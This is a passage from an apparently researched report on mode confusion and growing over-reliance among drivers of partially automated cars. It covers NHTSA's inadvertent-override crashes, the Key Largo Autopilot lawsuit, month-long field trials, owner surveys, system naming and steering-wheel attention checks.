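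Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study*, observed 21 people using a partially automated car on a public highway. Many accidentally switched the automation off because they had trouble with the physical controls. Some then believed the car was still driving itself when they were responsible for it. The researchers thought the car gave too few cues about mode changes. Participants liked the technology a great deal, and some showed complacent attitudes and behaviour. The same people could therefore be both complacent and confused, which makes the two hard to separate after a crash.

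### The 111 crashes NHTSA called "inadvertent override"

In the crashes NHTSA classed as inadvertent override, the driver appeared to have switched off only Autosteer, Autopilot's automatic steering, without meaning to or without knowing it. In some cases, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to pass the override threshold, and the car drifted out of its lane. In others, a series of smaller steering inputs changed the car's direction, and the car usually ran off the road without hitting another vehicle first.

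The agency found 55 such crashes in its detailed analysis and 56 in a later analysis that relied more on Tesla's own summaries. Together they make up 24% of the 467 crashes it judged relevant. These crashes were far less severe than the frontal collisions.

| | Inadvertent override | Frontal collision |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, January 2018 to August 2022 | 55 | 143 |
| Fatal crashes in that period | 0 | 9 |
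| People injured in that period | 1 | 49 |
| Crashes, August 2022 to August 2023 | 56 | 68 |
| Fatal crashes in that period | 0 | 4 |

NHTSA does not explain the difference in severity. One likely reason is that a car drifting off the road often hits a barrier at a shallow angle, whereas a car that drives into a parked truck loses nearly all its speed at once. Investigators who looked only at deaths would have missed this less severe kind of crash.

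In 43 of the 55 crashes (78%), the impact came less than five seconds after the driver's steering overrode Autopilot. A rough calculation shows how quickly a car can drift out of its lane. A US highway lane is usually about 12 feet wide and a Model S about 6.4 feet wide, so a centred car has 2.8 feet to spare on each side. At 70 mph, a car pointing one degree away from the direction of the lane moves sideways at about 1.8 feet per second and starts to cross the line in about a second and a half. At half a degree, it takes about three seconds.

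In most of these crashes, a false belief about the mode was probably dangerous only because the driver was also not looking at the road. A driver who is watching the road will probably see the car drift and correct it, whatever he believes about Autosteer, but one who is reading a message may not look up until the car is already over the line. Inattention alone doesn't explain the crashes, because the same glance at a phone would usually have done no harm if Autosteer had stayed on.

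NHTSA named driver disengagement, "coupled with the Autopilot system design", as the key contributor to these crashes. Mode confusion and complacency therefore overlap in this category, and nobody can divide the 111 crashes neatly between them.

Some of the crashes may not have involved mode confusion. A driver reaching for something on the passenger seat can pull the wheel with the other hand, which can both cancel Autosteer and point the car at the barrier. He may crash before forming any belief about which systems are on. A driver falling asleep might do the same. In each case, the log would record an override and no correction. NHTSA wrote only that drivers "may have" deactivated Autosteer inadvertently or unknowingly, and the logs do not support a firmer conclusion about what the drivers believed.

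Autopilot's design made accidental cancellation more likely to matter. Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, and if the driver overcame the resistance, Autosteer switched off completely. In the other makers' cars that NHTSA tested, lane centring paused while the driver made small steering adjustments and then resumed automatically. After steering around a pothole, a Tesla driver would have to realise that Autosteer was off and switch it on again, whereas the other cars would go back to steering when the driver relaxed his grip.

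NHTSA thought that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from sharing the steering with the car. The design also fit poorly with Tesla's check for hands on the wheel. Too little force on the wheel triggered a warning, enough force satisfied the check, and too much switched off the automated steering. This closely fits the textbook's description of a device on which one input has different effects, except that here the effect depended on how hard the driver pressed.

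Leaving the cruise control on probably made the change harder to notice, because the car kept its speed. If both functions had switched off together, the car would have begun to slow, and the driver might have felt it. But a car that suddenly slows whenever its driver touches the wheel could surprise the drivers behind it, which is an argument for Tesla's choice.

Automatic resumption may also have a drawback, because a driver might not know at a given moment whether he or the car is steering. Sarter and Woods were concerned about systems that change mode without a command, and a car that suspends and resumes its own steering does this repeatedly. The advantage is that if a driver wrongly assumes the car is steering, it will usually resume steering a moment later. NHTSA did not publish a count of override crashes for the other makers, so its comparison shows a difference in design but not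 how many crashes that difference caused.

The problem may have continued after the December 2023 recall. When the agency opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked, it told Tesla of 20 crashes since the remedy, 14 of which involved either front-end impacts or inadvertent disengagement. It did not give separate figures for the two.

### How much the earlier research had predicted

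Aviation researchers predicted this error well. They had identified the separate functions, the unnoticed mode changes, and people acting on outdated beliefs. The machines they studied, like Autopilot, worked well enough for people to stop checking them. They also recognised that design was partly responsible, which is close to what NHTSA concluded about 30 years later.

None of the pre-2016 driving experiments that bear on the other crashes tested the specific trigger, in which a small movement of the wheel cancels the automated steering while the cruise control holds the car's speed. The Warwickshire study, published in 2018, did record an unnoticed cancellation by a small steering input. It gave useful early warning of this category of crash, about three years before NHTSA began the investigation that counted these crashes. But the researchers observed the problem in people using the production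 system rather than predicting it from theory, and the first of these crashes in NHTSA's data also date from 2018.

Nobody seems to have predicted that such errors would account for about a quarter of the relevant crashes, and it is hard to see how a laboratory could have. An experiment might estimate how often people lose track of the mode. To turn that into a share of crashes, researchers would also need to know how often drivers are looking away at the time, how quickly they recover and how often other kinds of crash occur. Teslas travel an enormous distance on Autopilot, so if owners lost track of the mode even a hundredth as often as the drivers in Warwickshire did, nearly all of those episodes must have ended harmlessly.

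The share also depends on one manufacturer's design. If Tesla had made Autosteer resume automatically, many of these crashes might not have happened, even with the same drivers. Researchers who correctly predicted how people behave would still have been wrong about the number of crashes unless they also knew how Tesla would design the override.

### Key Largo and the accelerator pedal

In the crashes that NHTSA classed as inadvertent override, the cruise control was on and the steering was off. But in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019, a Tesla was still steering while its driver overrode the cruise control with the accelerator. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida gives the fullest account in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued shortly before the case went to trial.

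George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S home on Card Sound Road, an undivided two-lane road that ends at a T-intersection. Autopilot was on, and on that kind of road it limited the cruise control to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, and the car kept steering. After six seconds of such an override, the dashboard displays a message that the cruise control will not brake. The message appeared about 66 seconds before the crash. At 62 mph, a car travels more than a mile in that time.

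Insurance Journal (2025) reported from the trial that McGee had been on hold with an airline, trying to change a flight. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through the intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

The car's computer had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car neither sounded a warning nor braked. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot aborted and displayed a visual alert, although according to another passage in the order, there were no further alerts after the message about braking. McGee agreed that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed. He could have stopped in less than 200 feet with hard braking.

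He understood some of the car's limits. He testified that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that it would not stop for signs or traffic lights, and that driving safely was his job. But he also thought that if a parked car was in the way, his car "would stop and not hit it." At the trial, according to Fortune (2025), he said he had trusted the technology too much and had believed the car would warn him if it detected something ahead.

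Whether this was mode confusion depends on why he expected the car to stop. He may have missed or forgotten the message that the cruise control would not brake, and so been wrong about which functions were on. Or he may have believed that a Tesla always stops for a parked car, whatever its driver is doing with the pedals. That would be a mistake about what the car could do, which is closer to ordinary overtrust. His testimony fits either explanation, and he may not have been thinking about the car at all while he felt for his phone.

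The controls could easily have misled McGee. His foot on the accelerator might have reminded him that he had overridden the cruise control, just as a finger on the Shift key reminds people that they are holding it down. But drivers routinely press the accelerator to go faster, and nothing about the pedal suggests that pressing it also stops the car from braking on its own. Meanwhile, the automated steering continued as before.

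Six years after the crash, the two sides in the lawsuit had the car's logs but still disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled Autopilot's speed control and the automatic emergency braking. A driver would have had to work this out from one message on the dashboard.

Still, mode confusion is probably not the main explanation for this crash. The road ended at the intersection, a few miles from McGee's home, and he knew the car would not stop for a stop sign. Even if he had never touched the accelerator, he could not have expected Autopilot to handle that intersection while he searched the floor. The plaintiffs' engineering expert, Alan Moore, stopped short of saying the emergency braking should have activated.

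McGee's record also suggests a habit of inattention more than a momentary mistake about the mode. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for ignoring warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. He had been locked out once earlier on the day of the crash. Someone who did this regularly knew how to tell whether Autopilot was on, but may not have known how pressing the accelerator affected the braking.

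Mary Cummings, another expert for the plaintiffs, attributed the crash to complacency and confusion about what Autopilot could do. She conceded that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have been holding his phone without Autopilot. Tesla told NPR (*A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial*, 2025) that the crash "had nothing to do with" Autopilot, because McGee was speeding, looking for his phone and overriding the system. That is a reasonable point about the cruise control, but it leaves out that the car was still steering while he reached for the floor.

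In a more recent Texas crash that also involved the accelerator, a Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the pedal all the way down, overriding Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. That finding does not establish what the driver believed. Drivers of ordinary cars sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake, so an override alone is poor evidence of mode confusion.

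The Key Largo case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, went to trial in July 2025. Judge Beth Bloom had allowed the design-defect and failure-to-warn claims to proceed but dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation (Stempel, 2025). She also wrote that McGee's unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

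Under Florida law, the plaintiffs could prove a design defect by showing that a reasonable consumer in McGee's position would have expected the car to warn him or brake in time. A jury could find this without deciding which functions McGee himself thought were on, so the legal question is easier to answer than the similar psychological question of what he believed.

In August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who was not a defendant, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026). Tesla (2025) asked the judge to set the verdict aside, arguing that the car was not defective, its warnings were extensive and McGee alone caused the injuries. Judge Bloom refused in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supports"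 the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. On July 9, 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla the same day and lists the appeal as pending.

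## How reliance grows over weeks and months of ownership

The San Antonio driver had driven his Ford more than 11,000 miles before the crash, and the Mountain View driver had owned his Tesla for about four months. The typical simulator experiment lasted about an hour, and its participants were often new to the automation. If people supervise a car less carefully as they get used to it, such an experiment may observe them when they are most careful.

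### Why an hour is too short

Suppose again that a car fails to brake for something in its path once in 10,000 miles, and that its owner drives 1,000 miles a month with the automation on. He has about a 90% chance of getting through the first month without a failure, and a 55% chance of getting through the first six. In that time he may glance at his phone hundreds of times, and each time nothing bad happens. He can keep doing what has worked, perhaps for one second at first and later for three or four, without ever deciding that the car is reliable.

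Owners get nearly all of their experience with partial automation on gentle curves and in steady traffic, which the car probably handles well, and almost none with stopped vehicles in their lane.

A one-hour experiment can't reproduce months of an owner's trips. At 60 mph the participant covers only 60 miles, in an unfamiliar car and with the instructions fresh in his mind. But he can't be hurt in a simulator, so he may take risks on the first day that an owner would take only after months, or never.

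Psychologists call the wider process behavioural adaptation, meaning changes in behaviour that designers did not intend when they changed the road or the car. Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, cite a 2004 account by Saad and colleagues that divides this process into two phases. In the learning phase, drivers get to know a system and its limits, mostly by meeting different situations on the road. A one-hour session falls entirely within this phase. By the integration phase, the system has become part of their everyday driving.

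Large, Burnett and colleagues at the University of Nottingham went a little further by testing the same drivers repeatedly. In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour*, 49 drivers made a simulated commute on five consecutive days. Each journey took 30 minutes, and the drivers brought their own devices, according to *Drivers and conditionally-autonomous cars* (2019), an account by the RAC Foundation, the British motoring charity that commissioned the study. For part of the route the car offered Level 3 automation, so drivers could do other things until it asked them to take over. They showed high trust from the start, handed over control when they could and turned to their own activities. In an earlier study, *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour During Highly-Automated Driving*, six drivers also made five such journeys and quickly became absorbed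 in what they had brought.

These drivers had permission to look away, so neither study shows over-reliance. But most of them seem to have trusted the car on the first day, which casts some doubt on the idea that trust takes weeks to build. In a Level 2 car, the instruction to keep watching may stop drivers from looking away at first. Over the following weeks, their willingness to ignore that instruction could grow more than their trust does.

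### Month-long trials on the road

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) followed ten volunteers who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control and a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist, which added automatic steering but required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The longer people used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle electronics. With adaptive cruise control alone, they did so about as often as in manual driving, or less often.

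The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, ran the trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It announced results in November 2020, then found errors in how analysts had coded the video. The correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) states that drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The second figure probably compares Pilot Assist with manual driving. In a later analysis of the same group, the odds of hands-off driving with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks were about 17 times those in manual driving, but nearly ten times those with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks. Hands-off driving was less common than either ratio might suggest,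 rising from 0.5% of drivers' time with Pilot Assist in the first half of the trial to 6.2% in the second.

The later analysis, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), added two groups. Volvo dealers updated the software in June 2017 and July 2018, so each group used a different version. The side tasks in the table are those that occupied the eyes or hands, such as holding a phone, using the car's screen or eating.

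| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of Pilot Assist analysed, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours of Pilot Assist analysed, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |
| Time on side tasks with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Time on side tasks with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Time on side tasks in manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
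| Time on side tasks in manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B spent less time on side tasks with Pilot Assist than when they drove themselves, but in the last two weeks they spent more. A researcher who tested these 20 people only at the start could have concluded that partial automation made drivers more attentive. Throughout the study, group C spent about a third of its time with Pilot Assist on side tasks.

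The small number of hours in the table is a serious weakness. Over the whole month, the researchers analysed an average of about 16 minutes of driving with Pilot Assist for each driver in group A and about 18 minutes for each driver in group B. That is less than most people spend in a simulator experiment. The drivers probably used it somewhat more than this, because the researchers left out slow driving, ordinary roads and video too dark to code. But group B's result for the last two weeks comes from a total of 36 minutes of driving among ten people. They spent about nine of those minutes on side tasks, nearly all of them things like eating and grooming, so one or two long meals could explain much of the increase. With so little data, the estimated rise in group B's odds of doing a side task with Pilot Assist ranges from 1.2-fold to 16-fold, and group A's estimated threefold increase was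 not statistically significant.

Some of the increase may also come from a change in who was using the system. Across the three groups, drivers used automation slightly less in the second half of the trial. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some drivers tried it cautiously and then decided against it. If the careful drivers stopped using Pilot Assist, average attention with the system on would have fallen even if nobody had become more careless.

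Group C's drivers differed from the others in several ways. The researchers recruited them by weekly highway mileage instead of commute length, and their training stressed the system's benefits, while the other groups heard more about its limits. Their cars had the 2018 update, which made the reminders to hold the wheel more insistent. Like group B's cars, they also had the 2017 update, which kept the car steering in places where the original version stopped. Group C's drivers also used Pilot Assist far more, averaging two hours each by the end of the second week, compared with about ten minutes in group A. They may have gone through the same change as the other groups within a few days, or they may never have been cautious. The results are grouped into two-week blocks, so they can't show which happened, but they suggest that weeks of ownership are a poor measure of experience.

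### Owners and borrowers

Dunn and colleagues compared 30 people who drove their own cars for about a year with 120 people who borrowed a car for four weeks. Among the owners, the odds of doing a side task that used the eyes or hands were 1.8 times as high when automatic speed control and steering assistance were both on as when they were available but off. While doing a side task with both systems on, owners looked away from the road ahead almost 30% of the time. The borrowers, by contrast, did more side tasks when they drove manually.

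To explain the difference, Dunn and colleagues proposed that drivers go through three phases. In the novelty phase, they test the system and may not trust it much. In the second phase, they begin to over-rely on it, although ideally they also learn its limits. In the third, experienced users may become drowsy or inattentive because they have too little to do. The borrowers would still have been in the novelty phase, while the owners would have moved past it.

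This is plausible, but it is inferred from comparing two different groups, rather than from following the same drivers over time. The borrowers had received detailed training, while the owners had no formal training from the researchers. Owners had also chosen their cars, and people who like looking at their phones may be keener to buy a car that steers itself. The researchers matched each clip of an owner's automated driving with a clip of the same person driving manually at a similar time and speed. They did not do this for the borrowers, whose manual driving may have included more of the conditions in which people pick up a phone. Some of the owners' cars had only a simpler steering assistance that nudges the car back when it drifts, which SAE does not define as partial automation. That should have made those owners watch the road more, so it can't easily explain why they did not.

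Other findings fit the three phases badly. The researchers saw signs of drowsiness in 5.4% of the borrowers' clips with both systems on but in only 0.6% of the owners' trips, although the phases imply that drowsiness should be most common among experienced users. According to the summary by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2019), which published the study, the borrowers also had crashes and near-crashes at a significantly higher rate with the automation on than with it off, while the owners showed no significant difference. The Foundation suggests that the borrowers may have been exploring what the systems could do. If so, new users' experiments put them in some danger while they were still paying attention, and crashes need not rise steadily as attention declines over time.

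Several other road studies also found less change than the three phases would predict. Dunn and colleagues describe early results from MIT in which Tesla drivers using Autopilot stayed alert enough to anticipate difficult situations or respond to them at once. Those situations all ended with Autopilot switched off, so the results may have left out hazards that drivers failed to notice. Reagan and colleagues describe a study in which McDonnell and colleagues tested people before and after six weeks with a partially automated car. In the second test, the mental workload of using the automation had fallen only on the simpler of two highways, and overall it was higher than in manual driving. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* found that excessive misuse may be less common than its researchers first expected.

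### Learning what the alerts allow

Drivers also learn how the car monitors them. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot's reminders to hold the wheel escalated if a driver did not respond, and as a last resort the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

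By the fourth week, drivers got about a quarter more first-stage reminders per mile than in the first week, but about two-thirds fewer that escalated. They had learned how the sequence worked and responded before it became unpleasant. But around the time of a reminder they spent more time on other activities and looking away from the road, and they took their hands off the wheel sooner after it ended.

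People learned this so fast partly because the alerts were so frequent. The 14 drivers got 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles on Autopilot, or about one every three miles. At that rate, if a car missed an obstacle once in 10,000 miles, its driver would have more than 3,000 chances to learn about the reminders for every chance to learn about the obstacles.

Mueller and colleagues also find this encouraging, because people who adapt to a weak safeguard should adapt to a stronger one. Long lapses did become rarer during the month. But many short lapses may be no safer than a few long ones if the driver takes in little between them, and the San Antonio driver's brief looks at the road did not help him. The study examined only the seconds around each reminder, so it can't show how attention changed over whole trips. Its participants were also getting used to an unfamiliar car with a central touchscreen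 instead of an instrument panel, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to Autopilot.

The researchers expected few or no lockouts but recorded 16. One volunteer had 12 of them, mostly in the first half of the month, and responded faster as the weeks passed. The Key Largo driver had 23 lockouts in three months, a lower monthly rate than this volunteer's. An average over 14 people would hide drivers like these, who may account for a large share of the risk.

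### What regular users believe

A survey can reach many more owners than a study using instrumented cars, but it relies on what they report. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2023) surveyed 604 regular users of three systems in 2021: Tesla's Autopilot, ProPILOT Assist from Nissan and its luxury brand Infiniti, and General Motors' Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving on some roads.

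| | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Text at least sometimes with the system on | 49% | 44% | 19% |
| Text at least sometimes with the system off | 14% | 18% | 10% |
| Look away for more than a few seconds at least sometimes with the system on | 54% | 44% | 22% |
| Look away for more than a few seconds at least sometimes with the system off | 12% | 19% | 10% |
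| Have had to intervene suddenly when the car did something unexpected | 25% | 48% | 23% |
| Have owned the car for more than 25 months | 48% | 59% | 30% |

IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) described the people in the first row as comfortable treating their vehicles as fully self-driving. They may not all have done so, and most had free-flowing highway traffic in mind. But about half of the Super Cruise users were comfortable not supervising the car at least some of the time.

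Almost half of the Autopilot users surveyed had at some point had to intervene suddenly, yet 42% were comfortable not watching. The survey did not report how many users were in both groups. If many were, the Mountain View driver's decision to keep using Autopilot after a near miss would look fairly ordinary.

The survey can't show that comfort grows with ownership, because each person answered it only once. Comparing the systems gives little support to the idea either, since Autopilot users had owned their cars longest but Super Cruise users were the most comfortable looking away. The two groups also differed in age, and their systems worked differently, which may have hidden any effect of time. The researchers excluded people who never or almost never used their system, which removed those whose experience had put them off. Some answers may not have been serious, since six per cent of Autopilot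 users reported sleeping at least sometimes while driving with Autopilot off.

AAA (2022), the American motoring association, reported that new owners understood their driver-assistance technology better after six months but still had gaps in their knowledge compared with people who had received a short, intensive training session. A small group had become overconfident, wrongly believing that their driving experience had made them experts.

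### Experienced drivers and early predictions

The Mountain View and San Antonio drivers' familiarity with their cars is consistent with reliance growing during ownership, but it is weak evidence for it because almost any driver who crashes would be familiar with his car. The first month makes up only about 2% of a four-year ownership. Even if owners were as attentive on the last day as on the first, nearly all crashes would involve people who had been using the system for a while. To detect growth, investigators would need to compare crash rates per automated mile for new and experienced users. In an individual case, they would need a record of how the driver had behaved when the car was new.

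Earlier trips matter most in explaining the Delray Beach crash, where Autopilot had been on for only about ten seconds. Researchers can't study the effect of earlier trips in an experiment where each participant drives only once.

Short studies may not have underestimated how much drivers would do other things once they felt free to look away. In the Leeds simulator, where drivers were allowed to watch a film, a DVD was running for between a quarter and almost half of the fully automated drive. Group C drove on real highways with instructions to supervise, and did side tasks for about a third of the time they used Pilot Assist. The measures differ, but a single afternoon in the simulator gave a reasonable idea of what some drivers would do on the road without permission.

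Short studies could mislead about drivers who start out cautious. An early test of groups A and B would have got even the direction of the effect wrong. The best available estimates suggest that the odds of a side task then grew roughly three- or fourfold over a month, but they rest on so little driving that the true figure could be much smaller or larger. The field trials may also have stopped too early, since even group C's drivers averaged only about three hours, or roughly 180 miles, of analysed driving with Pilot Assist.

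Long before these trials, several researchers expected reliance to grow over time. Bainbridge's 1983 warning about automatic controls with a long good record applies more to months in a control room than to minutes in a laboratory. Farber's 1999 warning against judging drivers by a single drive and the two phases that Saad and colleagues described in 2004 reflect the same expectation. Naujoks and colleagues added some evidence from the road in 2016, when Autopilot was already on sale. According to Reagan and colleagues, that study found that people with experience of adaptive cruise control took on more side tasks when the car also steered.

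None of these researchers predicted how quickly attention would fall or where the decline would stop. Bainbridge and Farber also wrote before cars had reminders to hold the wheel, so they could not have described drivers learning when the reminders would come. Bainbridge came closest, with an example of operators who filled in a log without taking in the numbers.

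## Names, steering-wheel sensors and unrestricted roads

Drivers adapt to what a car lets them do, and some cars allow much more than others. Critics of Autopilot have focused on its name, its use of steering-wheel force to check that drivers were engaged, and its availability on almost any road with clear lane markings. Tesla had made these choices by October 2015, so only earlier research can count as a warning about them.

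### What a name suggests

Nearly all the research on names came after Autopilot. *What's in a Name* (Abraham, Seppelt and colleagues, 2017) reports an online survey of what people expected from driver-assistance systems. Respondents associated "Cruise" with lower levels of automation. "Assist" seemed to leave them unsure whether the system was assisting the driver or the other way around.

A 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers compared the names of five partial-automation systems then on the market. Interviewers asked each driver about two of the names, without saying which company made the system or what it did. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reported that drivers were more likely to think each behaviour in the survey was safe with Autopilot than with any other system. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% thought it would be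 safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. About 800 people judged each name, so chance can't explain a gap that large.

Super Cruise, one of the other four names, was the only one of the five systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. At most a third of respondents thought this was safe. Most therefore misjudged Super Cruise too, but by underestimating what it allowed, which is less dangerous than overestimating it.

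Few of these people had used such a system, and owners can judge a system by much more than its name. In the 2021 survey of regular users, more Super Cruise users than Autopilot users were comfortable letting the car drive while they weren't watching the road. If names had a strong and lasting effect, more Autopilot users should have been comfortable doing this.

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, used a real car to test how the presentation of a system affects drivers. They disguised a Cadillac with Super Cruise and trained 90 drivers to use it. For some drivers, the training materials called the system "DriveAssist" and stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. For the others, the materials called it "AutonoDrive" and stressed what it could do. Both versions contained the same basic safety information,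 and neither contained anything false. However, the AutonoDrive video showed the driver smiling with her hands behind her head, and later using both hands to open a water bottle.

After the training, 88 of the 90 knew they had to pay attention to the road and be ready to take over at all times. But the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid a collision by itself in all eight situations described, including one with a deer walking towards the lane. They were also more willing to eat or hold a phone conversation with the system on. As on the Swedish test track, people could know the rule and still expect the car to act. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the name, because the tone and pictures also changed.

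Participants then used the system for about 35 minutes of mostly uneventful driving on a highway in Maryland. Both groups became more confident about some situations, including ones the car could not handle. The drive undid some of the caution that the training had encouraged. In the DriveAssist group, the share who thought the car would slow down for a tight curve if the set speed was too high rose from 27% to 62%.

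Two studies that Singer and Jenness cite show when experience corrects a misleading introduction to a system. In 2013 Beggiato and Krems gave each of 51 people either an accurate description of an adaptive cruise control system, one that left out its possible problems, or one that added problems it did not have. Over three simulator drives in six weeks, all three groups' beliefs became more accurate, and the group that had not been told about the possible problems trusted the system least by the end. Two years later, Beggiato and colleagues had 15 people drive a real car with adaptive cruise control ten times. The drivers tended to forget limits that they had learned about in training but never encountered.

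Together these results suggest that a misleading name does the least harm where the system fails often, because drivers soon learn the system's limits, and could do more harm where failures are rare, as when a truck crosses the road. The 2013 experiment, which predates Autopilot, was a reasonable warning that a manufacturer's description would shape trust at first, but it gave no reason to expect the effect to last.

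None of this research directly links a product's name to a crash. The closest result comes from a German simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), in which 40 people read an introduction written either to raise or to lower their trust in a Level 3 system. Those who read the favourable introduction looked at the road less and took over more than a second later in an emergency. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group. Level 3 drivers may look away from the road, so these people were not misusing the system, but the introduction changed their behaviour as well as their beliefs.

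### The steering wheel as a measure of attention

Driving depends mainly on sight, and a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. The NTSB concluded in 2017 that steering-wheel torque was a "poor surrogate" for engagement with driving. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether holding the wheel helps drivers respond when the automation fails without warning.

Autopilot also let drivers go a long time without applying torque to the wheel. In the Williston car, at speeds above 45 mph, the first reminder came after one to five minutes if the system detected no hands on the wheel. A car at 74 mph travels more than six miles in five minutes. At 45 mph or below, the system gave reminders only on fairly sharp curves. The wait was longer when the car was following another vehicle, although a vehicle ahead can hide a stopped one, as it did at Culver City. Touching the wheel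 restarted the sequence, and drivers could do this as often as they liked.

Tesla shortened the wait in September 2016. European regulators soon adopted a much stricter rule for lane-keeping systems, which must give a first warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and deactivate after a minute. The table compares Autopilot with Ford's system and with the standard for top ratings from Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars. The details come from the NTSB's Williston and 2026 reports.

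| | What the car checks | When the first alert comes |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot at Williston, above 45 mph | Torque | After 1 to 5 minutes |
| Autopilot from September 2016, above 45 mph on roads Tesla preferred | Torque | After 2 minutes, or 3 behind another vehicle |
| BlueCruise, hands required | Torque and gaze | After 15 seconds without torque, or 5 seconds looking away |
| BlueCruise, hands-free | Gaze | After 5 seconds looking away |
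| Euro NCAP standard | Gaze | After 3 seconds looking away, or 10 seconds in total out of 30 |

Researchers had long known how to measure attention better than by steering-wheel torque. The NTSB pointed out in 2017 that they had used eye-tracking cameras in driving simulators for years. A simulator study that measured attention only by wheel torque would probably have been hard to publish. General Motors put a camera in Super Cruise, and the NTSB asked six other manufacturers to find something more effective than torque. By 2026 the board considered the responses of five of them acceptable.

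NHTSA had also sponsored research on how to keep drivers attentive. Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015), in *Human factors evaluation of level 2 and level 3 automated driving concepts*, tested prototype cars on test tracks. Part of the work examined whether prompts could return a distracted Level 2 driver's attention to the road, and whether they kept working over time. NHTSA published the report in August 2015, two months before Tesla released Autopilot. By then the agency evidently regarded inattentive drivers as a practical problem for designers.

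A test track is a good place to find out whether a sound or a light gets drivers to look up. But the result applies only if the car can detect that the driver has looked away, which a torque sensor can't do. A short test also can't show what happens after drivers have had thousands of reminders. In the month-long Tesla trial, drivers learned to work around the reminders.

### Who chooses the road

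According to the manual for the Williston car, Autosteer was for "highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". Limited-access roads have entrance and exit ramps, so trucks don't normally turn across them, which makes them much safer for a system that can't detect crossing traffic. But Tesla left it to drivers to follow this advice.

The Williston driver spent much of his last trip on State Road 24, which has two lanes and no central divider. The software classed it as a "non-preferred" road and limited him to 5 mph over the speed limit, but still let him use Autopilot. He then turned onto Highway 27A, which has a median along most of its length but also has intersections, including the one where he died. The software classed this road as "preferred" and would have let him go 90 mph.

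Tesla therefore had a way of telling roads apart and used it to set speeds. Its "preferred" category was looser than the advice in its manual. In 2017 the NTSB asked manufacturers to make such systems work only in the conditions they were designed for. Tesla had changed the timing of the alerts on different roads after the crash, but drivers could still use Autopilot wherever the lane markings were good enough.

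In the later crashes at Williston, Delray Beach, Key Largo and Warrenton, drivers were using Autopilot on roads with intersections or driveways. If Tesla had restricted it to limited-access highways, all four would have had to steer for themselves. They might still have crashed, but they would have had a stronger reason to watch the road. The restriction would have changed nothing in the crashes at Mountain View, Culver City, San Antonio and Philadelphia, which happened on freeways.

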